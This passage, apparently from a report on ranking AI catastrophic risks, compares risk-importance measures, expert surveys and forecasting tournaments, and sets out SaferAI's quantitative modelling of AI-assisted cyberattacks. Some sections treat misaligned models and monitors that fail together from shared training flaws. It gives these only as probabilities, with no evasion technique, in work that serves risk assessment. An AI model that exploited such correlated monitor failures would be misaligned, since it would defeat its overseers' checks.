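*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists four conditions that only this method satisfies together. The shares must sum to the total, and two causes with identical effects must get identical shares. A cause that never makes any difference must get zero. When several risks are combined, each cause's share of the combined risk must equal the sum of its shares of the separate risks. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to groups of interacting AI agents. It measures the risk of an extreme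 event against a safe baseline and divides that risk among the agents' individual actions.

The measures can also rank the same failures differently. Suppose a person could cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing a model. This second route is independent of the first, has a 0.6% chance of happening, and needs no other failure. The total risk is now about 1.6%.

| Measure | Misaligned model | Failed oversight | Misuse |
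|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the failure | 10% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Birnbaum | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| Fussell–Vesely | 63% | 63% | 38% |
| Risk reduction worth | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Risk achievement worth | 6.6 | 6.6 | 63 |
| Shapley share | 31% | 31% | 38% |

Misuse ranks last by Fussell–Vesely importance and by risk reduction worth because the joint route, in which the other two failures occur together, contributes more of the risk. It ranks first by Shapley share because that measure divides the joint route's contribution between the other two failures. Misuse also ranks first by Birnbaum's measure, by a wide margin, because raising its probability by one percentage point raises the probability of catastrophe by almost one percentage point.

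The Shapley share has three drawbacks as a basis for a ranked list, although it seems the natural choice. It understates what a remedy would achieve, since perfect oversight would remove 1 percentage point of risk but the Shapley share of failed oversight is about half that. It also changes when someone divides a category. If someone splits "failed oversight" in the two-failure example into "the monitor misses it" and "the auditor misses it", and both must happen, each of the three necessary failures gets a third of the risk. Misalignment's share falls from a half to a third, although no probability has changed. Finally, the Shapley share is hard to calculate. Splitting risk among the MIT Repository's 24 subdomains would require the risk for each of about 17 million combinations, which a computer model could supply but a panel of experts could not.

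Nuclear engineers have used importance measures for decades but are cautious about them. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC that the definition of importance is "somewhat arbitrary". Some plants rated a part as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely value exceeded 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeded 100, or if it exceeded lower cut-offs on both. Other plants used different cut-offs, and the committee said nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of reactor damage. It preferred to calculate how each available decision would change that frequency, and to use importance measures only where that was too difficult.

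### Failures with a shared cause

The calculations above assume that oversight fails independently of whether the model is misaligned. In practice, the same flaw may cause both problems. Suppose a company trains its monitoring system on the same data as the model it monitors, and there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the data makes the model misaligned and also prevents the monitor from noticing. Each system also fails for unrelated reasons, which brings its overall failure rate to 10%. The chance that both fail is now about 5.3% instead of 1%. Anyone who tested the model and the monitor separately would still find a 10% failure rate for each and could easily miss the difference.

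Fixing the data would cut the risk to about 0.3%, so the flaw accounts for roughly 95% of the risk. But a list containing only "misaligned model" and "failed oversight" would omit it. An NRC glossary of risk terms defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause, and a common-mode failure as one in which the components also fail in the same way. The model and the monitor have a common cause but different failure modes, since the model acts wrongly and the monitor raises no alarm. Birnbaum's measure in its usual form assumes that components fail independently, and Rausand warns against using it when failures share a cause. A better approach is to enter the shared flaw in the fault tree as a separate event and recalculate.

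AI developers rely heavily on layers of protection, so how much safety they can claim depends partly on whether those layers fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, to see how much their weaknesses overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, adding more of them would give no extra protection. For example, three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would let through one dangerous action in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they always failed together.

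Outside events can also weaken several safeguards at once. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* describes a war or pandemic that pushes many AI systems beyond the conditions they were trained for while distracting the people who oversee them. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure. A race between developers could have a similar effect without any sudden shock. If commercial pressure doubled the failure rate of all three independent safeguards, from 10% to 20%, the chance that all of them failed would rise eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. An analyst who doubled each rate separately, leaving the other two at 10%, would see the risk only double. The reactor committee likewise warned that a group of parts can matter a great deal even when no single part does.

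Methods for handling dependence exist but are not yet routine in AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that researchers have few systematic ways to compare the importance of different catastrophic AI scenarios. Simple risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. Bayesian networks can represent the connections by giving the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes, but experts find it difficult to estimate those conditional probabilities accurately.

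### Multiplying scores

Many organisations avoid estimating probabilities by scoring each risk on a simple scale. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team traditionally scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means hardest to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

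A failure with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detection 5 gets 50. A failure that scores 4 on all three scales gets 64, so the team would deal with it first, even if only the other failure could kill people.

The scores are ordinal, meaning they indicate only order. Severity 10 is worse than severity 5, but it may be twice as bad or a million times as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, a flaw in the method that *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) identifies. Suppose each extra point on any scale meant ten times the risk. The scores should then be added, which gives 16 for the failure that scored 50 and 12 for the one that scored 64. The first failure would be 10,000 times as serious as the second.

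*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes several other defects. The scores can produce only 12% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the largest below 1,000 is 900. Some numbers, such as 60 and 120, each arise from 24 different combinations. An extra point of severity adds 64 if the other two scores are 8, but only 1 if they are both 1. The international standard for FMEA now includes the sum of the scores as an alternative for logarithmic scales, though as many as 75 combinations can share the same total. Ciani and colleagues compared the alternatives on a train's air conditioning and concluded that the traditional product of the scores is still suitable in many real cases. That may be true of air conditioning, but AI failures range from a wrong answer to the death of millions, and no ten-point scale with roughly equal steps can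 cover that range.

The car industry, where the method was standard, has since moved away from it. AIAG (2019), a car-industry association, announced a handbook that replaces the risk priority number with tables of "action priority". Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the reason with two failures that both score 240 under the old method. One has severity 10 but is usually caught before the product leaves the factory. The other almost always reaches the customer but causes only a minor annoyance. The new tables give the most weight to severity. Even the old practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

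Multiplied scores are still in use for AI. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker Nvidia scores hazards from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The middle bracket is the severity score, and it has no term for the number of people harmed. A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets 2.5, while an intermittent one that begins instantly gets 3. A slow, permanent loss of human influence would therefore count as less severe than a sudden fault that comes and goes. A sample entry in the document gives disinformation a risk of 49, though no combination of the listed scores produces 49. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI criticizes Nvidia for not explaining how it arrives at the component scores. Simkin and colleagues say the exact size of a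 risk offers little insight and the relative level across models and types of risk is far more valuable. But multiplying ordinal scores does not give reliable relative levels either.

Risk matrices have similar problems. A matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, usually coloured from green to red. Governments use them too. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid. Suppose a two-by-two matrix counts a likelihood of at least 1% a year and a toll of at least 100,000 deaths as high. The invented pandemic (A) is high on both, so it lands in the red square. The attacks (B) and the AI takeover (C) are each high on only one, so both are amber. Yet C has 100 times the expected deaths of A and 250 times those of B.

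Finer grids reduce such errors without removing them. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. When more frequent risks are less severe, a matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions. AI risks probably follow this pattern, since minor incidents are far more common than disasters. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people particularly praise matrices when they have little or no data. But scarce data are a good reason to give wide ranges for *p* and *x*, and a matrix hides how wide they are. It also puts a disaster that kills two million people in the same top row as one that kills two billion.

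### Choosing a measure for a decision

An emergency planner deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve needs the total risk of a pandemic, because patients will need beds whether or not AI was involved. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the risk that the release would add, and should estimate this both for its own release and for all similar models together. A government trying to rule out disasters from which society could not recover needs a tail probability, with the threshold set at the level of harm that would make recovery impossible. Plain probability is most useful for staffing an incident-response team, which will spend most of its time on frequent, smaller events.

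To choose between safeguards, analysts need to compare what each could realistically achieve. Rausand calls this the credible improvement potential. The analyst replaces a failure's current probability with the best attainable one, instead of with zero, and recalculates the risk. In the two-failure example, the risk was 1%. If a given budget could reduce either misalignment from 10% to 8% or oversight failures from 10% to 4%, the first option would leave a risk of 0.8% and the second 0.4%, so the money should go to oversight. None of the importance measures would show this, because they all score the two failures equally. The recalculation also follows the reactor committee's advice to measure the effect of each decision directly.

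Importance measures are better suited to narrower tasks. Risk achievement worth identifies the safeguards that would increase a company's risk the most if they lapsed. Birnbaum's measure helps researchers decide which estimates to refine. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates and then looking for good data on the components that score high on this measure, since more precision about the others would hardly change the result. A Shapley split could help divide the cost of an accident among the parties responsible, because the shares add up to the total.

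The common measure that the second premise requires therefore exists only once someone has specified the decision. Researchers can make their work useful for several decisions by publishing, for each scenario, its probability with and without AI, the range of possible death tolls, the failures that must coincide, and any causes those failures share. An official who receives only the final ranking cannot work out from it how the scenarios would rank for a different decision.

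## Rankings built from expert judgement

Researchers can't estimate how often AI catastrophes happen by counting past ones, so those who want numbers often use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists. Most earlier surveys asked about the danger from AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues, at the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, asked about 24 risks separately and published their ranking in June 2026.

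Researchers have used the Delphi method to rank failure modes. In this method, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, they see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the group by reputation alone.

### How the study worked

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications on AI risk or governance. The 24 risks were the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts estimated severity only for risks in their own field, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

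For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it a 20% chance. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" began at a million deaths or losses of $100 billion. Each level also had descriptions for eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and to democracy.

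Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The main ranking uses mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability. If an expert gives the five levels 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the mean is

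0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.45.

### The results

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
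| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, they still put all 24 above 5% and five above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was the risk of inequality and unemployment.

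The order within the table means little. Three risks tie for first place, and the gap between first and fifth is 0.05 on a five-point scale. All five intervals for the chance of catastrophe include 17% and 18%. The experts may still consider some of the risks more likely than others to cause a catastrophe, but these results give a regulator no good reason to treat the first risk very differently from the fourth.

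Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would also change the list. AI misalignment is not in the top five by mean severity, but experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, well above the figure for false information. The mean can hide such differences because it treats the five levels as evenly spaced. An expert who is certain of "substantial" harm gives a mean of 3, and so does one who splits the points equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic", though only the second sees any chance of catastrophe.

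The effect of the mitigations is harder to interpret. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce than others, or assumed that work on them had already begun. The estimates also started higher, which left more room for them to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these explanations. They kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, and they accept that experts probably imagined different policies as a result.

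### How a catastrophe can be an ordinary loss

Some of the panel's written comments suggest that a 21% chance of catastrophe within five years need not mean a 21% chance of mass death. Several experts treated $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, apparently because five years at that rate add up to $100 billion. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that, and another made the same point about AI-enabled financial scams.

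The financial threshold is easy to reach this way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites an FBI figure of nearly $21 billion for reported losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to roughly $100 billion, so the rating depends largely on how much of this crime an expert attributes to AI. A panellist assessing unemployment similarly noted that if a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well for most people.

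The scale also had a gap between "severe" and catastrophic losses. After a trial with six experts, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to neither level, and one panellist asked where to put it. Another asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. How experts treated this baseline risk could move a risk a long way up or down the list.

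Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures into an overall chance of disaster, because they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The total depends on how much the outcomes overlap, which can't be determined from the published figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every catastrophe on the list also counted as a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the total would be only 21.5%.

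### What worried the experts most

In a separate question, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of experts chose them, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common set of facts) tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%.

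Competitive dynamics tied with two other risks for the highest mean severity but was not among the five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially vivid, or care about things that the severity scale does not measure.

Three entries (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization) appear in the top five by severity, in the top five concerns and among the five risks that stay above 10% with mitigations. Appearing on all three lists is better evidence for putting them near the top than their exact positions on any one list. The first two overlap so heavily, though, that they may be closer to one priority than two.

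### The study's limits and its authors' replies

The panelists were AI risk specialists, who may be worse at estimating probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That is a good reason to trust specialists' accounts of how a risk might unfold, but a weaker reason to trust their probability estimates.

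They also concede that their categories are broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. Finer categories would have made the survey too long, since experts also had to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. The researchers tested the scale on the six trial participants and adjusted it to address the mismatched kinds of harm. They regard some imprecision as unavoidable when one scale covers everything from privacy to pandemics.

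The survey produced a ranking of perceived danger. It did not cover which safeguards would work or what they would cost, and Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on mitigations. A government choosing where to spend money would need both the ranking and evidence on mitigations.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and it calls for stronger controls, enforceable rules and some international coordination. The frameworks it cites are two US agencies' guidelines for dams. But the study describes its figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and says that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The case for stronger controls may well be right, but it would be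 more convincing if it did not depend on that threshold.

### When a Delphi study settles a disagreement

A Delphi study is good at resolving disagreements that arise because people understand the question differently or because some know things that others don't. One panellist first thought that schools were "minimally vulnerable" to failures among interacting AI agents. After considering other experts' comments, the panellist changed this to "highly vulnerable", citing schools' tutoring bots, grading systems and sensitive student records.

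Other disagreements persist because nobody has the evidence to resolve them. On misalignment, one panellist doubted that AI tools could yet form goals of their own. Another expected that by 2030 models would complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought dangerous misalignment could easily go undetected. Panellists might see where they differ by reading each other's comments, but they can't learn from them how often such systems cause catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. They say misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization were especially hard to judge because of a lack of historical frequencies.

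Disagreements about values also persist. The panel broadly agreed that AI users and the public are most vulnerable, and that general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies bear most responsibility for reducing the risks. It agreed less on how much responsibility belongs to actors in the middle, such as companies that provide computing power. The answer depends on how far back along a chain of causes someone thinks blame should reach, so more data about accidents would not settle the disagreement.

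For the vulnerability and responsibility ratings, Saeri and colleagues counted an answer as a consensus only if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. For severity, they set no consensus test and reported average distributions. An average may not match any expert's view. If half a panel gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other half gave it 40%, the average would be 21%, close to the study's highest figures.

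Stable answers don't prove careful agreement. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, which saved time but also let tired participants leave them unchanged. Experts whose answers converge may also be converging on the same mistake.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) aimed to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran it from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

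Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers also paid participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap in percentage points was widest on AI. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts were also generally more pessimistic about biological risk.

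Neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In line with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

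The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, or the time of 100 new researchers. So people can sometimes agree on a ranking even when they disagree widely about the underlying probabilities. The ranking may still depend on the size of the disaster. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against about 2%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

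Results since then have not shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good argument for large panels, though the median does not correct a bias that most members share.

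### Who ends up on a panel

The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore came from people who were willing to join an unusual project and stayed with it.

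The Delphi study had similar problems. Its organisers could track responses from 826 people invited by them or by other participants, and 163 of these (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered. Among those who named an employer, only 9 worked for a company developing the most advanced AI and 12 for a government. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

A low response rate matters when people's views affect whether they respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI experts put some risk at 20% and the other half at 2%, for a true average of 11%. If 30% of the more worried experts answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, the overall response rate is 20%, the same as in the Delphi study. The survey's average is then 15.5%, and adding more respondents in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

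This could distort the Delphi study's ranking by inflating some risks more than others, because a different group rated each risk. The 34 people who assessed environmental harm were those who claimed expertise in it, and people who choose to study a danger may think it larger than their colleagues do. In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so general pessimism may also affect the ratings. If one field attracts more pessimistic people than another, its risk will rank higher for reasons unrelated to the risk itself.

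Many panellists rated several risks, and Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so researchers could partly correct for differences in the experts' general pessimism. They could compare two risks using only the experts who rated both, so that each person's pessimism affected both ratings. The groups would be smaller, but if one risk still ranked higher, the result would be more convincing.

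The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter, since the two groups' figures differ by a factor of eight.

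### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the surveys are monthly and cover AI's future abilities, adoption and effects, as well as people's reasons for their beliefs. The institute revised its first report after a reader identified an error in how it had presented a question about other people's future judgements, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

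In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, so the superforecasters were more pessimistic on this question. But such an event could be far smaller than the catastrophes the two groups disagreed about in 2022.

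The experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity depended on how fast AI improves. If progress to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, they gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI comes to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1% and 10%. The Delphi study's "business as usual" scenario described what companies and governments would do but left each expert to assume how fast AI would progress, which probably explains some of the spread in that study's answers.

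The two panels' figures are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the major harm event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 16% by that year. The Delphi panel put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The most likely explanation is that the panels answered different questions. LEAP asked about a single event, while some Delphi experts added up five years of losses, and the Delphi scale also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy.

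LEAP's forecasters also described how they expected a major harm event to happen. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. The Delphi study combined cyberattacks and weapons in one entry, so its ranking cannot show whether its experts would also have placed cyberattacks above weapons.

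## Rankings built from causal models

The experts in the Delphi study and the 2022 tournament estimated the chance of a catastrophe as a whole. With a causal model, researchers instead list the steps by which a hazard would become a harm, estimate the chance of each step, and combine the estimates into an overall chance. Two people who disagree about the overall chance can then look for the step where their estimates differ.

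Nuclear engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* links it to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, likelihood and consequences. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. People who model AI risks have few failure records like those reactor engineers can consult for pumps and valves, so they combine incident data, tests of AI models and expert judgement.

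### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method that SaferAI developed by working on cyberattacks.

The researchers first choose which attack scenarios to model, describing each by its actor, target and method. Their example lists produced 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they kept a small set that was plausible, common in past data or likely to change with AI. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, which they think is acceptable when looking only 12 months ahead.

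**2. Build the model.** For deliberate misuse, the yearly risk is a product of four factors:

risk = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product of the steps an attacker has to complete:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, because an attacker who is good enough for the first step is more likely to manage the second. If an attacker can complete a step in either of two independent ways, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but a model divided this way can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the outcome as a whole.

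**3. Estimate the baseline.** The researchers first estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI, based on historical rates and case studies. An expert in the field then reviews each scenario. To test whether this review caught errors, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three.

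**4. Pick key risk indicators.** These are measurable quantities that give evidence about a step. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. Controlled trials of people working with and without AI are more informative, but their results go out of date quickly. A benchmark must also include tasks that the best models still fail, or it can't measure further progress.

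**5. Map the indicators to uplift.** Experts suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, then estimate each factor for attackers who have that AI. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links benchmark scores to risk. For each estimate, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They discuss the first round of answers before giving a second. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

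The sixth step combines the experts' estimates by simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Using one expert per run means that a pessimist's high figures are multiplied with each other, not mixed with other experts' figures. Many runs together produce a distribution of yearly damage.

### A worked example

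Suppose criminal groups attack small companies, and an attack succeeds only if the group completes three steps. In this invented example, the chances of completing the steps without AI are 30%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to a 6% chance of success. With AI, each step's chance rises by ten percentage points, and the chance of success rises to 12%.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
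| Groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 6% | 12% | × 2 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $60 million | $259 million | × 4.3 |

The expected damage more than quadruples even though no factor more than doubles, so someone who looked at only one row would underestimate the effect of AI.

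Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four figures with AI is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. The number of groups, for example, would be between 80 and 180. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of simulated results runs from about $115 million to $583 million, all well above the $60 million baseline. If instead all four errors always go in the same direction, the range runs from $51 million to $1.3 billion, and the experts can no longer be confident that AI adds any risk.

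The correlations between errors therefore matter as much as the size of the errors. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with 10 parameters has 45. Such correlations are likely, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is often good at the others. SaferAI's method accounts for some of them by making each step conditional on the previous ones. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, though more criminals would presumably try an attack that worked more often.

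### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers try to achieve at each stage, and measures all harm in dollars.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. They assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers required 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason. Covering all nine scenarios this way would have taken far too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary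 specialists with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than at baseline, and higher still with an AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase with the 2025 AI. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

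The seven-out-of-nine result is weak evidence of how widely AI helps attackers, because the researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make no significant difference. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average by itself. For example, if the baseline damage has a 90% chance of being $1 million and a 10% chance of being $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. An estimator who gives a narrow, symmetrical range around $2 million for damage with AI doubles the most likely figure but lowers the average.

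Both human experts and simulated ones made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. The simulated experts also sometimes wrongly assigned less risk to an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though it could solve the easier ones too. Human experts made mistakes as well. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, and seems to have ignored the baseline.

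If the simulated estimates were too low by the same factor in every scenario, the ranking would still be right. The study has human estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, so it cannot show whether the factor was the same in the others. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method may be circular, because the systems estimating the risk are of the same kind as the systems that create it.

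To find out what drove each increase, Murray and colleagues used the Shapley value on a logarithmic scale. Because the four factors multiply, a factor's share is then simply

log(increase in the factor) / log(increase in the total).

In the worked example, the probability of success accounts for 47% of the increase, the number of attempts for 28%, and the other two factors for about 12% each. No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, so a safeguard that mainly reduces the number of attempts might reduce the risk from one kind of attack a lot and from another only a little.

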